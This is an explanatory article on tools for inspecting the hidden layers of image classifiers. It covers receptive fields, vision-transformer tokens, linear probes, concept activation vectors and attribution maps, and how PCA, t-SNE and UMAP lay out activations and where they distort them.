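# Concept localization maps and UMAP projections for inspecting image classifiers

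## The hidden layers of an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The hidden layers lie between the picture and the scores. Each layer computes new numbers from the outputs of earlier layers, and the numbers it outputs for one image are its activation. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for, because they depend on weights that training adjusts until the scores are right on labelled pictures.

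Researchers inspect hidden layers with projections and concept localization maps (CLMs), among other tools. A projection, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, plots many images as points on a plane according to their activations. A CLM is a heatmap over a single image that marks the regions a layer's signal for a concept depends on. A concept is a property that people can name and label in images, such as stripes or lipstick.

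The main reason to look inside a classifier is that it can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) created such a case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a version of the set with a different share of wrong captions. When they tested the networks on photographs without captions, accuracy stayed high for cabs, but for cucumbers it was lower the more reliable the captions had been in training. Some of the networks had therefore relied on the captions, which a test on captioned photographs would not have revealed.

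Medical images carry the same risk even when nobody introduces it deliberately. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and listed rulers and dark corners in the photographs as possible confounders. If rulers appear more often next to melanomas, a network can gain accuracy from them even though they aren't a symptom.

### One image through a convolutional network

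*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network that is often inspected in this way. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters across the crop. At each position, a filter multiplies the 7 by 7 by 3 block of numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each one produces a 112 by 112 grid of sums. The 64 grids are the layer's channels, and together they form its activation, an array of 112 by 112 by 64 (height by width by channels).

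Later layers do the same to the array before them. The grid shrinks in stages to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the channels grow from 256 to 2,048. The last block therefore outputs 7 by 7 by 2,048 numbers, which one can picture as 49 positions with a list of 2,048 numbers at each. The network then averages every channel over the 49 positions:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} a_{ijc}$$

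Here $a_{ijc}$ is the value of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The pooled activation $p$ has one number per channel. For each class $k$, a final layer takes the dot product of $p$ with the class's weights and adds a constant, $z_k = w_k \cdot p + b_k$, which gives 1,000 class scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

How much of the picture lies behind one of the 49 positions? The receptive field of a position is the part of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a plain chain of layers:

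$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of layer $l$'s filter and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$'s filter moves. ResNet-50's first layer has $k = 7$ and $s = 2$, so its positions have receptive fields 7 pixels wide. The next operation has a window of 3, which adds 2 times 2 pixels and brings the width to 11. By the last block it is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the picture. Neighbouring positions there sit 32 pixels apart, and it is tempting to treat each as a report on its own 32-pixel square, yet every pixel in the image can affect every one of them.

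Pixels do not count equally, though, because a central pixel reaches the position through many more paths than a pixel at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of this effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field fills a smaller fraction of the theoretical one as networks get deeper. Simulated networks came close to this prediction. In real networks, the effective field also widens during training. A position in a late layer of a convolutional network therefore mostly reflects the area around it, though this isn't guaranteed for any given image.

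### Patch tokens in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into a grid of $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches, and the grid stays the same size from layer to layer. The network maps each patch to a vector, which has 768 numbers in the model called ViT-Base, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The network also has a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch, and computes the class scores from its final state.

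All 197 vectors keep the same number of dimensions through every layer. Their values change mainly through self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so the whole image can affect any token from the first layer on.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that vision transformers keep information about location in their final layer despite this mixing. They measured how closely the vector at each final-layer position matched each part of the input across many images. In vision transformers, tokens away from the edges matched their own patch best, while in ResNets the match was much more diffuse. Part of the difference came from how the class scores are computed. When they trained a vision transformer to classify from the average of its tokens, with no class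 token, its tokens lost much of their tie to location.

By contrast, the 2022 paper *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports that in the last layer, a single patch token used in place of the class token correctly classified 75.75% of validation images on average. This suggests that all tokens in that layer held much the same content. Both studies find that the deep layers before it preserve position, so an earlier layer is the safer place to look for local information.

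Some tokens are exceptions. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) examined tokens with unusually large values in DINOv2-G, a large model. A linear classifier could recover an ordinary token's position in the image 45% of the time, against 8% for these outliers. The outliers were better at predicting the class of the whole image, at 68% against 50%. The pattern changed in two transformers with a hierarchical design, so the finding does not apply to every model. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) offers the hypothesis that outliers arise because training lets irrelevant background patches stand in for the meaning of the whole image.

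### What can be taken from a layer

Anyone who wants to analyse a layer has to decide which of its numbers to keep.

| What one keeps | ResNet-50, last block | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full array | 100,352 numbers | 150,528 numbers, without the class token | Nothing, at the price of size |
| One position's vector | 2,048 | 768 | The other positions |
| Pooled vector | 2,048 | 768 | Where each signal was, and which signals coincided |

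The full array is often too large to work with. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that early layers of one popular network output a few million numbers per image, so a linear classifier on them needs gigabytes of weights and may memorise its examples. One of their remedies is to average each channel. A linear classifier on the full array also has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so stripes on the left and stripes on the right are different inputs to it.

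Pooling removes that difference along with all other spatial information. A channel with the value 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a channel with the value 1 everywhere, so a strong response at one position becomes indistinguishable from a weak response across the whole image. Pooling also removes information about which features occurred together. If separate channels respond to colour and to shape, a red triangle beside a blue square can give the same pooled vector as a blue triangle beside a red square.

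Pooling tokens into a single vector loses measurable information. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) predicted people's brain-wave recordings from two vision transformers, and predictions from the class token plus every individual patch token were consistently better than predictions from pooled tokens. A single vector may be enough for coarse classification or retrieval, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out, but it usually isn't enough to find a concept within an image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, describes localization from image-level information as hard, which is why some methods work on single positions.

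### Probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest test of what a layer holds is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, collects the activations $h$ for a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, so the probe cannot alter what it measures. Alain and Bengio trained probes along ResNet-50 to predict the image's class. The error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, because the later layers hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. They cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier layers, since a layer can only pass on or lose what reaches it.

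A good probe result is weak evidence about what training has taught a network. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio reduced the probe error from 8% to 2% using layers with random weights, before the network was trained.

A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a probe for one concept. Kim and colleagues collect images that show concept $C$ and random images for contrast, and feed both sets to the network. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations at layer $l$. With $a$ for an image's activation, the classifier's rule is

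$$v_C \cdot a + b > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the concept is present}$$

and the CAV is $v_C$, the direction at right angles to the boundary between the groups. The quantity on the left is the image's concept score. Kim and colleagues use the full array, flattened into one long list; some later methods pool it first. In some cases thirty example pictures were enough.

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) takes the further step of relating the concept to a class. For each image $x$ of class $k$, one computes how the class score $h_k$ changes when the activation moves slightly along the CAV, and then counts the images for which it rises:

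$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } k}$$

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that the zebra score rises along the stripes direction for nine zebra pictures in ten. TCAV does not measure the size of the increase. Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the score for the mild grade rose along the direction for a kind of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade, and the network did often grade mild cases too high.

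### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each pixel or region affects a chosen output, usually a class score. The most direct method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, or pass the score back through the layers and divide it among the pixels. The map shows which regions affect the output but not which features of those regions matter, so a bright patch on a cat's ear may reflect the ear's shape, fur or colour.

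People also read these maps poorly. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers maps from the caption experiment and asked them to rate how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Three questions about a concept

We can use these tools to ask whether a layer encodes a concept, where in the image the concept's signal comes from, and whether the classifier uses the concept. Nicolson and colleagues also distinguish between representing a concept and using it. An invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

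Suppose a network classifies photographs of ships as ferries or cargo ships, and its pooled activation has just two channels. The first rises when the picture contains gulls and the second when it contains a quay. Most ferries in the training set were at a quay, and the network learned a ferry score equal to three times the second channel. Someone then computes a CAV for gulls from example photographs taken in many different places, and gets (1, 0). This vector perfectly separates pictures with gulls from pictures without them, so the network encodes the concept, and a heatmap of the concept score highlights the gulls. But the ferry score does not change along (1, 0), so the classifier does not use gulls.

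If we change only the example photographs, so that every gull is at a harbour and every gull-free picture is from inland, both channels now separate the two sets, and the linear classifier might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). Part of the "gull" signal then comes from quays, so a heatmap will mark a quay even with no bird near it. For every image, the ferry score rises by 2.4 per unit along this direction, so TCAV is 1. A reader would conclude that gulls raise the network's ferry score, although painting them out of the photograph would not change it.

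Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images to recognise the class "striped triangles", whatever their colour, but triangles were the only red shapes in the training images. The concept "red" received a high TCAV score, although the network is unlikely to have relied on it, since it made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. In their melanoma network, CAVs for rulers and dark image edges reached 80 to 90% accuracy, while those for clinical signs reached only 60 to 75%. The confounders were therefore easier to read out of the layer than the clinical signs, but these accuracies do not show whether the diagnosis depended on them.

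A projection helps answer the first question, whether the activations distinguish images with the concept. They probably do if those images gather in one part of the plane. A projection of pooled activations can't show where the concept is in each image, because pooling removes that information. A CLM addresses this second question, but it locates whatever the CAV picked up, which may not be the intended concept. The third question, whether the concept affects the class score, requires a measurement that involves the score, such as TCAV, an attribution map, or a test that changes the image itself. Neither a projection nor a CLM includes such a measurement.

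## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place activations on a plane

A projection starts from one vector per image, usually the pooled activation of a chosen layer. For 10,000 photographs and the last block of ResNet-50, the vectors form a table with 10,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The projection method replaces each row with two coordinates. People often colour the points by class afterwards, but the standard forms of PCA, t-SNE and UMAP compute the positions without class labels.

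A plane cannot preserve all the distances among points in 2,048 dimensions, so every method distorts some of them. The methods differ in which distances they preserve.

### PCA: a fixed linear map

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation $\bar{x}$ from each activation $x$ and finds the direction $u_1$ along which the images vary most. It then finds $u_2$, the direction of greatest variance at right angles to $u_1$. An image's coordinates are two dot products:

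$$y = \big(u_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x}),\; u_2 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)$$

The formula works for any activation, including one from an image outside the original set. Unlike the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot, PCA's axes also have a meaning, because each entry of $u_1$ gives one channel's contribution to the horizontal position. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced UMAP, therefore recommend PCA or another linear technique to anyone who needs to interpret the dimensions.

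PCA keeps only two perpendicular directions, which may shorten the distance between two images but can't lengthen it. Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the layer as they are on the plot, and points that overlap may still differ greatly in the 2,046 dimensions that the plot leaves out.

Curved data are a bigger problem for PCA. Suppose someone photographs a toy car 72 times while it turns through a full circle. Neighbouring photographs are similar and the last resembles the first, so the 72 vectors lie along a closed loop that may wind through many dimensions. A linear projection onto a plane can put opposite sides of the loop on top of each other. McInnes and colleagues report that PCA destroys much of this structure in COIL-100, a set of 100 objects photographed in this way (they used raw pixels, not activations). Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing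 Data using t-SNE* that linear methods focus on keeping dissimilar points far apart, but that keeping very similar points close together usually matters more for data on a curved surface.

PCA is often a first step even when another method produces the final plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE, which made the distances faster to compute and removed some noise.

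### t-SNE

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding. It converts the distances between activations into probabilities, does the same for the distances on the plane, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

For each image $i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on its activation $x_i$ and gives every other image $j$ a share of the total according to its distance:

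$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from image to image. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each image's shares that perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

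Perplexity acts as a smooth count of neighbours. If an image had only three neighbours, all at the same distance, each would get a share of one third and the perplexity would be 3. If they lay at distances 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and $\sigma_i$ were 1, the shares would be 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13, and the perplexity would fall to 2.57. The search ends at a smaller $\sigma_i$ in dense regions than in sparse ones.

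The shares are not symmetric, since $j$ may be important to $i$ without the reverse being true. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of images $n$, so that all pairs together sum to one:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Averaging also ensures that an outlier's position always affects the loss, because its shares still sum to one however far it is from the other images.

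On the plane, where image $i$ has position $y_i$, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE uses a Student-t curve on the plane instead of a Gaussian because of what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. If points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in 1,024 times as many neighbours, but on a plane it provides only four times the area. Moderately distant points therefore don't fit at moderate distances and have to go further out. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian on the plane too, and the many small attractions to these displaced points pulled all the points together in the centre. The Student-t curve has much heavier tails, so before normalisation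 a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 9.9 on the plane, compared with 2.1 under the Gaussian. Moderately dissimilar images can then sit far apart without pulling on each other, which accounts for part of the white space in a t-SNE plot.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

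The t-SNE loss penalizes placing near neighbours too far apart much more than placing dissimilar images too close together. If a pair of near neighbours has $p = 0.01$ but $q = 0.001$ in the plot, it adds 0.023 to the loss. If a dissimilar pair has $p = 0.001$ but $q = 0.01$, its own term is slightly negative, at −0.0023. This second mistake still raises the total loss a little, because the $q$ values must sum to one and the excess is missing from other pairs.

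To reduce the loss, t-SNE moves every point a little against the gradient, over and over:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}$$

The points move as if a spring joined every pair, pulling them together when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and pushing them apart when it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from a tiny random cloud at the origin and took 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. This draws similar images into tight clumps, leaving empty space for the clumps to move past each other into a better arrangement.

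Every step involves every pair of points, so the original program was impractical for much more than 10,000 images. Later versions save time by treating each group of distant points as a single point.

### UMAP

UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, avoids most of these pairs. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP took 87 seconds on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, compared with 1,450 seconds for a widely used fast version of t-SNE and 292 for a newer one. They derive the method from algebraic topology, but the program computes a weighted graph and its layout.

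It begins by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of every image. For speed, the search is approximate. For image $i$, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour. Each of the $k$ neighbours gets a weight that falls with its distance beyond $\rho_i$:

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

All other images get a weight of 0. The program sets $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights sum to $\log_2 k$, a target that McInnes and colleagues picked by experiment.

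Take $k = 3$ and an image whose neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Then $\rho = 1$, and the distances beyond it are 0, 0.5 and 1. The condition on $\sigma$ is

$$1 + e^{-0.5/\sigma} + e^{-1/\sigma} = \log_2 3 \approx 1.585$$

With $u = e^{-0.5/\sigma}$ this becomes $u + u^2 = 0.585$, which gives $u \approx 0.414$ and $\sigma \approx 0.567$. The three weights are 1, 0.414 and 0.171. (The published software counts each image as its own first neighbour, so a setting of 3 there would leave only two others.)

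The weights in this example don't show how far away the neighbours are. Neighbours at 10, 15 and 20 give $\rho = 10$, $\sigma \approx 5.67$ and the same three weights. Neighbours at 101.0, 101.5 and 102.0 also give these weights. The nearest neighbour always gets the weight 1, however far away it is. This follows from UMAP's assumption that the data are spread evenly over some curved surface, which is the "uniform" in its name. Real data rarely are, so UMAP gives each image its own unit of distance to make the assumption approximately true.

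As in t-SNE, the weights in the two directions between a pair can differ. UMAP combines weights $a$ and $b$ into $a + b - ab$. If we read the weights as the probabilities of two independent links, this is the probability that at least one link exists. In the example, suppose the weight from the second neighbour back to our image is 0.5. The combined weight is then 0.414 + 0.5 − 0.207 = 0.707. If our image isn't on that neighbour's list, the weight stays at 0.414.

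For two points at distance $d$ on the plane, the similarity is

$$\nu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,d^{2b}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that set the shape of the curve (not the weights above). With $a = b = 1$, this is t-SNE's curve before normalisation. McInnes and colleagues give $a \approx 1.929$ and $b \approx 0.7915$ for the default settings at the time. With these values, two points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.34.

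The stated loss is the cross-entropy between the weights $\mu$ and the similarities $\nu$, summed over all pairs:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j}\left[\mu_{ij}\log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1 - \mu_{ij})\log\frac{1 - \mu_{ij}}{1 - \nu_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term shrinks when linked images move together, and the second shrinks when unlinked images move apart. Unlinked pairs far outnumber links, so UMAP samples the unlinked pairs. In each pass over the data, called an epoch, it picks each link with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two images together. It then draws random images, five by default, and pushes one of the two away from them. The step size shrinks to zero over the run. If symmetrising leaves the weights in the worked example unchanged, the link of weight 1 is picked in every epoch and the link of weight 0.171 in about one epoch out of six.

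### The loss that UMAP really minimises

Sampling was meant as a shortcut to the stated loss, but Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that it leads to a different one. Let $d_i$ be the sum of the weights on image $i$'s links, $m$ the number of random images drawn per link, and $n$ the number of images. In one epoch, image $i$ starts about $d_i$ pulls, and after each of them UMAP draws $m$ of the $n$ images at random. A particular image $j$ therefore comes up about $d_i m / n$ times. Averaged over both directions, the repulsion between the pair has the weight

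$$r_{ij} = \frac{(d_i + d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

In the stated loss, the repulsion weight is $1 - \mu_{ij}$, which is 1 for nearly every pair. The effective weight $r$ is only about 0.0008 with 10,000 images, five random draws and the worked example's total weight of 1.585 for both images in the pair. Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on gene measurements from roundworm cells. The stated repulsion weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043. During the run, the stated loss rose for long stretches, while the loss they had derived fell and matched the loss on the sampled pairs almost exactly.

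With so little repulsion, the best similarity for a pair on the plane changes as well:

$$\nu^*_{ij} = \frac{\mu_{ij}}{\mu_{ij} + r_{ij}}$$

For the weights 1, 0.414 and 0.171, and $r = 0.0008$, the targets are 0.999, 0.998 and 0.995. UMAP therefore pulls all three neighbours as close as possible, and the differences between their weights have almost no effect on where they should end up. The weights still affect how heavily the loss counts each link, but this matters little in practice. When Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights in the roundworm data, so that each cell's furthest listed neighbour got the largest weight, the plot looked much the same and was, if anything, more compact.

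In their simplest test, Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional and started it from the correct layout. UMAP shrank the ring's width almost to a line. The stated loss was about 70,200 for this result, compared with 63,000 for points scattered infinitely far apart, so actually minimising that loss would have destroyed the picture. They tentatively suggest that UMAP works well because sampling happens to bring total attraction and total repulsion to a similar size.

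Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) used this result in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* to relate the two methods. t-SNE divides each similarity on the plane by the sum over all pairs, typically between $50n$ and $100n$. UMAP behaves roughly as if it divided by a fixed number, $n(n-1)/2m$. For 10,000 images and $m = 5$, this is about ten million, compared with half a million to a million for t-SNE. With a larger divisor, linked points need larger similarities to match the same data, so they have to sit closer together, which is why UMAP plots usually have tighter clusters. By changing the divisor, Damrich and colleagues turned a t-SNE-like plot of handwritten digits into a UMAP-like one. When they increased it further, the clusters began to merge. They recommend looking at several plots along this range, since the tightness of the clusters in any one plot partly reflects the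 choice of method.

### What the settings change

| Setting | Method | Where it enters | Default or usual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | t-SNE | Width of each image's Gaussian | 5 to 50 |
| n_neighbors | UMAP | Number of neighbours $k$ in the graph | 15 |
| min_dist | UMAP | Shape of the similarity curve on the plane | 0.1 |
| Distance metric | Both | Distances between activations | Euclidean |
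| Starting layout | Both | Position of each point before the first step | Random in the original t-SNE, spectral in UMAP |
| Random seed | Both | All random choices during a run | Not fixed in UMAP |

Perplexity and n_neighbors both determine how many other images count as near. *Basic UMAP Parameters*, a page in the UMAP documentation, demonstrates n_neighbors on 800 random colours, each described by four numbers. At a value of 2, the plot broke into short chains and single points. At 20, it gave a good overview of how the colours relate. At 200, the broad arrangement was clear, but individual colours no longer always lay next to their closest match. The colours were drawn uniformly at random and contained no groups, so the fragments at low values came from chance and the setting.

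Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the results as fairly robust to changes in perplexity within the usual range. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) are more cautious because they found, in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, that a small perplexity tends to break the plot into spurious pieces. Both statements can be true if the problem occurs mostly at low perplexities, but a reader who sees only one plot can't tell whether its perplexity was too low for that data set.

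The min_dist setting defines a target curve that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then decays exponentially. UMAP picks $a$ and $b$ to fit that curve, and the graph itself doesn't change. Moving two linked points closer together than min_dist does little to improve the layout's fit to the graph. Low values give dense clumps and strings, and high values spread the same points more evenly. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist an essentially aesthetic parameter. Its default differs between programs, which is easy to overlook when comparing published plots. The Python version uses 0.1, while *Dimensionality Reduction with UMAP*, in the uwot documentation, lists 0.01 for an R version.

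The choice of distance metric can change which images are nearest neighbours. Suppose a layer has two channels, and three images have activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 1). By Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbour of (1, 2) is (2, 1), at 1.41, while (2, 4) is 2.24 away. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the vectors, so (2, 4) is at distance 0, because it has the same balance of channels at twice the strength, and (2, 1) is at 0.2. Euclidean distance is suitable when the strength of a layer's response matters, and cosine distance when only the pattern matters. In the developers' demonstration with colours, UMAP arranged them along a line when distance was measured by the red value alone, and in a circle when it was measured by hue.

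The starting layout mostly affects the large-scale arrangement. By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, a rough arrangement computed from eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph. It can also start from random positions, the first two PCA coordinates, or any positions the user supplies, according to the UMAP documentation's *UMAP API Guide*. McInnes and colleagues argued that UMAP captures more of the global structure than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman, whose work Damrich and Hamprecht discuss, attributed this to the starting layout, since t-SNE also captured more global structure when it started from a similarly informative one. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as recommending that both methods start from PCA. An arrangement of clusters that comes from the starting layout is only as trustworthy as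 that layout.

The random seed controls the random starting layout in t-SNE, and the sampling and parts of the neighbour search in UMAP, so different seeds give different plots. Fixing the seed makes a plot reproducible but no more accurate than plots from other seeds. McInnes and colleagues measured a related kind of instability on a million blood-cell measurements. They projected a random sample of the data, then shifted, rotated and scaled the result to fit the same cells in a projection of the full set. UMAP's error per point with 5% of the cells was lower than t-SNE's with any of the larger samples. They also warn that UMAP's approximations can give poor layouts for fewer than about 500 points.

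### Why a new image has no ready-made place

PCA learns a formula and applies it to each image separately. Standard UMAP and t-SNE instead solve directly for the positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the images in the set, so they give no formula for placing any other image. Each position also depends on all the others, so the same photograph can get a different position when it is projected with different images.

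One way to place a new image is to freeze the existing points and search for the position that minimises the new point's loss. Liu and colleagues use this idea to analyse t-SNE. It is valid only if adding or removing one image hardly changes the rest of the plot, so they tested this by deleting single images from a set of photographs represented by a classifier's features. The layout changed by about 4% of its overall size, whether the set had 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 images. The resulting rule gives a position for every possible input, but it is not continuous, so a slight change in an activation that lies between two groups can move its point from one cluster to the other.

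UMAP's software has a built-in transform step for the same purpose. It finds a new image's nearest neighbours among those already in the plot and uses them to position it in the existing layout. This lets users compare test images with training images, or images from before and after some change, on one fixed plot. The risk is that an out-of-distribution image, one unlike anything the classifier was trained on, also gets a place on the plot, because it still has nearest neighbours, even if they are distant. The API guide describes a similar effect within the original set. Some metrics have a maximum distance, and an image at that distance from all the others gets full-strength links to an arbitrary selection of them. The disconnection_distance setting removes such links.

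Parametric UMAP goes further and learns a map. It trains a neural network $f_\theta$ that takes an activation and outputs two coordinates, and it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ where ordinary UMAP would adjust the positions:

$$y_i = f_\theta(x_i)$$

Each training step uses a small batch of links and draws the random images for repulsion from the same batch. Damrich and Hamprecht derive a slightly different effective loss for this version, but the repulsion is again far weaker than stated and their main conclusions still hold. Damrich and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers to produce plots of handwritten digits that resembled those of ordinary UMAP, and they did the same for close relatives of t-SNE.

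After training, parametric UMAP places a new image with one pass through its network, and the position does not depend on which other new images come with it. PCA also places each new image independently, but parametric UMAP's map is curved and its axes still have no meaning. Training constrains the network only near the training images, so the position of a very different image depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) also describes progressive UMAP, a variant for data that arrive in a stream.

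### What the losses reward and what they leave loose

Both t-SNE and UMAP penalise a plot most for separating near neighbours, and they tend to keep those neighbours together. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this for t-SNE on 6,000 handwritten digits by giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% when they found neighbours from the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% when they used the two t-SNE coordinates.

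The gaps between clusters have far less influence on the loss. In a UMAP plot of 10,000 images with the default 15 neighbours, $r \approx 0.002$. With $a = b = 1$ for simplicity, moving two unlinked clusters of 1,000 images each from 10 units apart to 20 lowers the loss by about 0.000015 per pair, or 15 over all one million pairs. Stretching the links inside one of the clusters from 0.5 to 1 unit raises the attractive part of the loss by about 900. So once two clusters have separated, the loss barely depends on whether they are near each other or at opposite edges of the plot. The same holds for t-SNE, because $p_{ij}$ is close to zero for pairs in different clusters and the repulsion fades with distance.

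t-SNE also discards some information about separation before the layout begins. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between images leaves all the $p_{j|i}$ unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that clearly separated and barely separated data can produce identical plots.

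UMAP and t-SNE also fail to preserve cluster size and density. An image with neighbours at distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and one with neighbours at 10, 15 and 20 get identical UMAP weights, so a group of near-identical photographs and a group of very varied ones can cover similar areas of the plot. t-SNE has the same effect because it widens the Gaussian in sparse regions until the perplexity matches. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Narayan and colleagues in which UMAP expanded dense regions and contracted sparse ones. To address this, Narayan and colleagues developed densMAP, which adds a loss term rewarding agreement between local density in the data and on the plane. The UMAP software includes densMAP as an option and by default applies the extra term only in the last 30% of the epochs. The term affects how tightly neighbours surround each point, so the gaps between clusters remain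 as loosely constrained as before.

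## What projections have shown about image classifiers

t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep near neighbours together, so their plots are best suited to finding out which things have similar activations. The things are usually images, but a point can also stand for a whole class, a single position in a layer, or a heatmap. Some findings from these plots have support from a separate test, such as editing a photograph and checking whether the classifier changes its answer. Others depend on the plot alone.

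### Class separation before and after training

Until the mid-2010s, papers mostly used projections of hidden layers as illustrations. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used them to study how training changes a layer. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They projected the last hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images with t-SNE and coloured the points by digit.

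Rauber and colleagues measured the separation with the "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that belong to its own class. With ten digits, scattering the points at random would give about 10%. A projection of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. The hidden layer scored 83.78% before training, when its weights were still random, which was much higher than they expected. After 100 passes through the training data, the digits separated far more clearly.

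As with linear probes, neat clusters in a projection are weak evidence that a network has learned anything unless there is a plot of the untrained network to compare them with.

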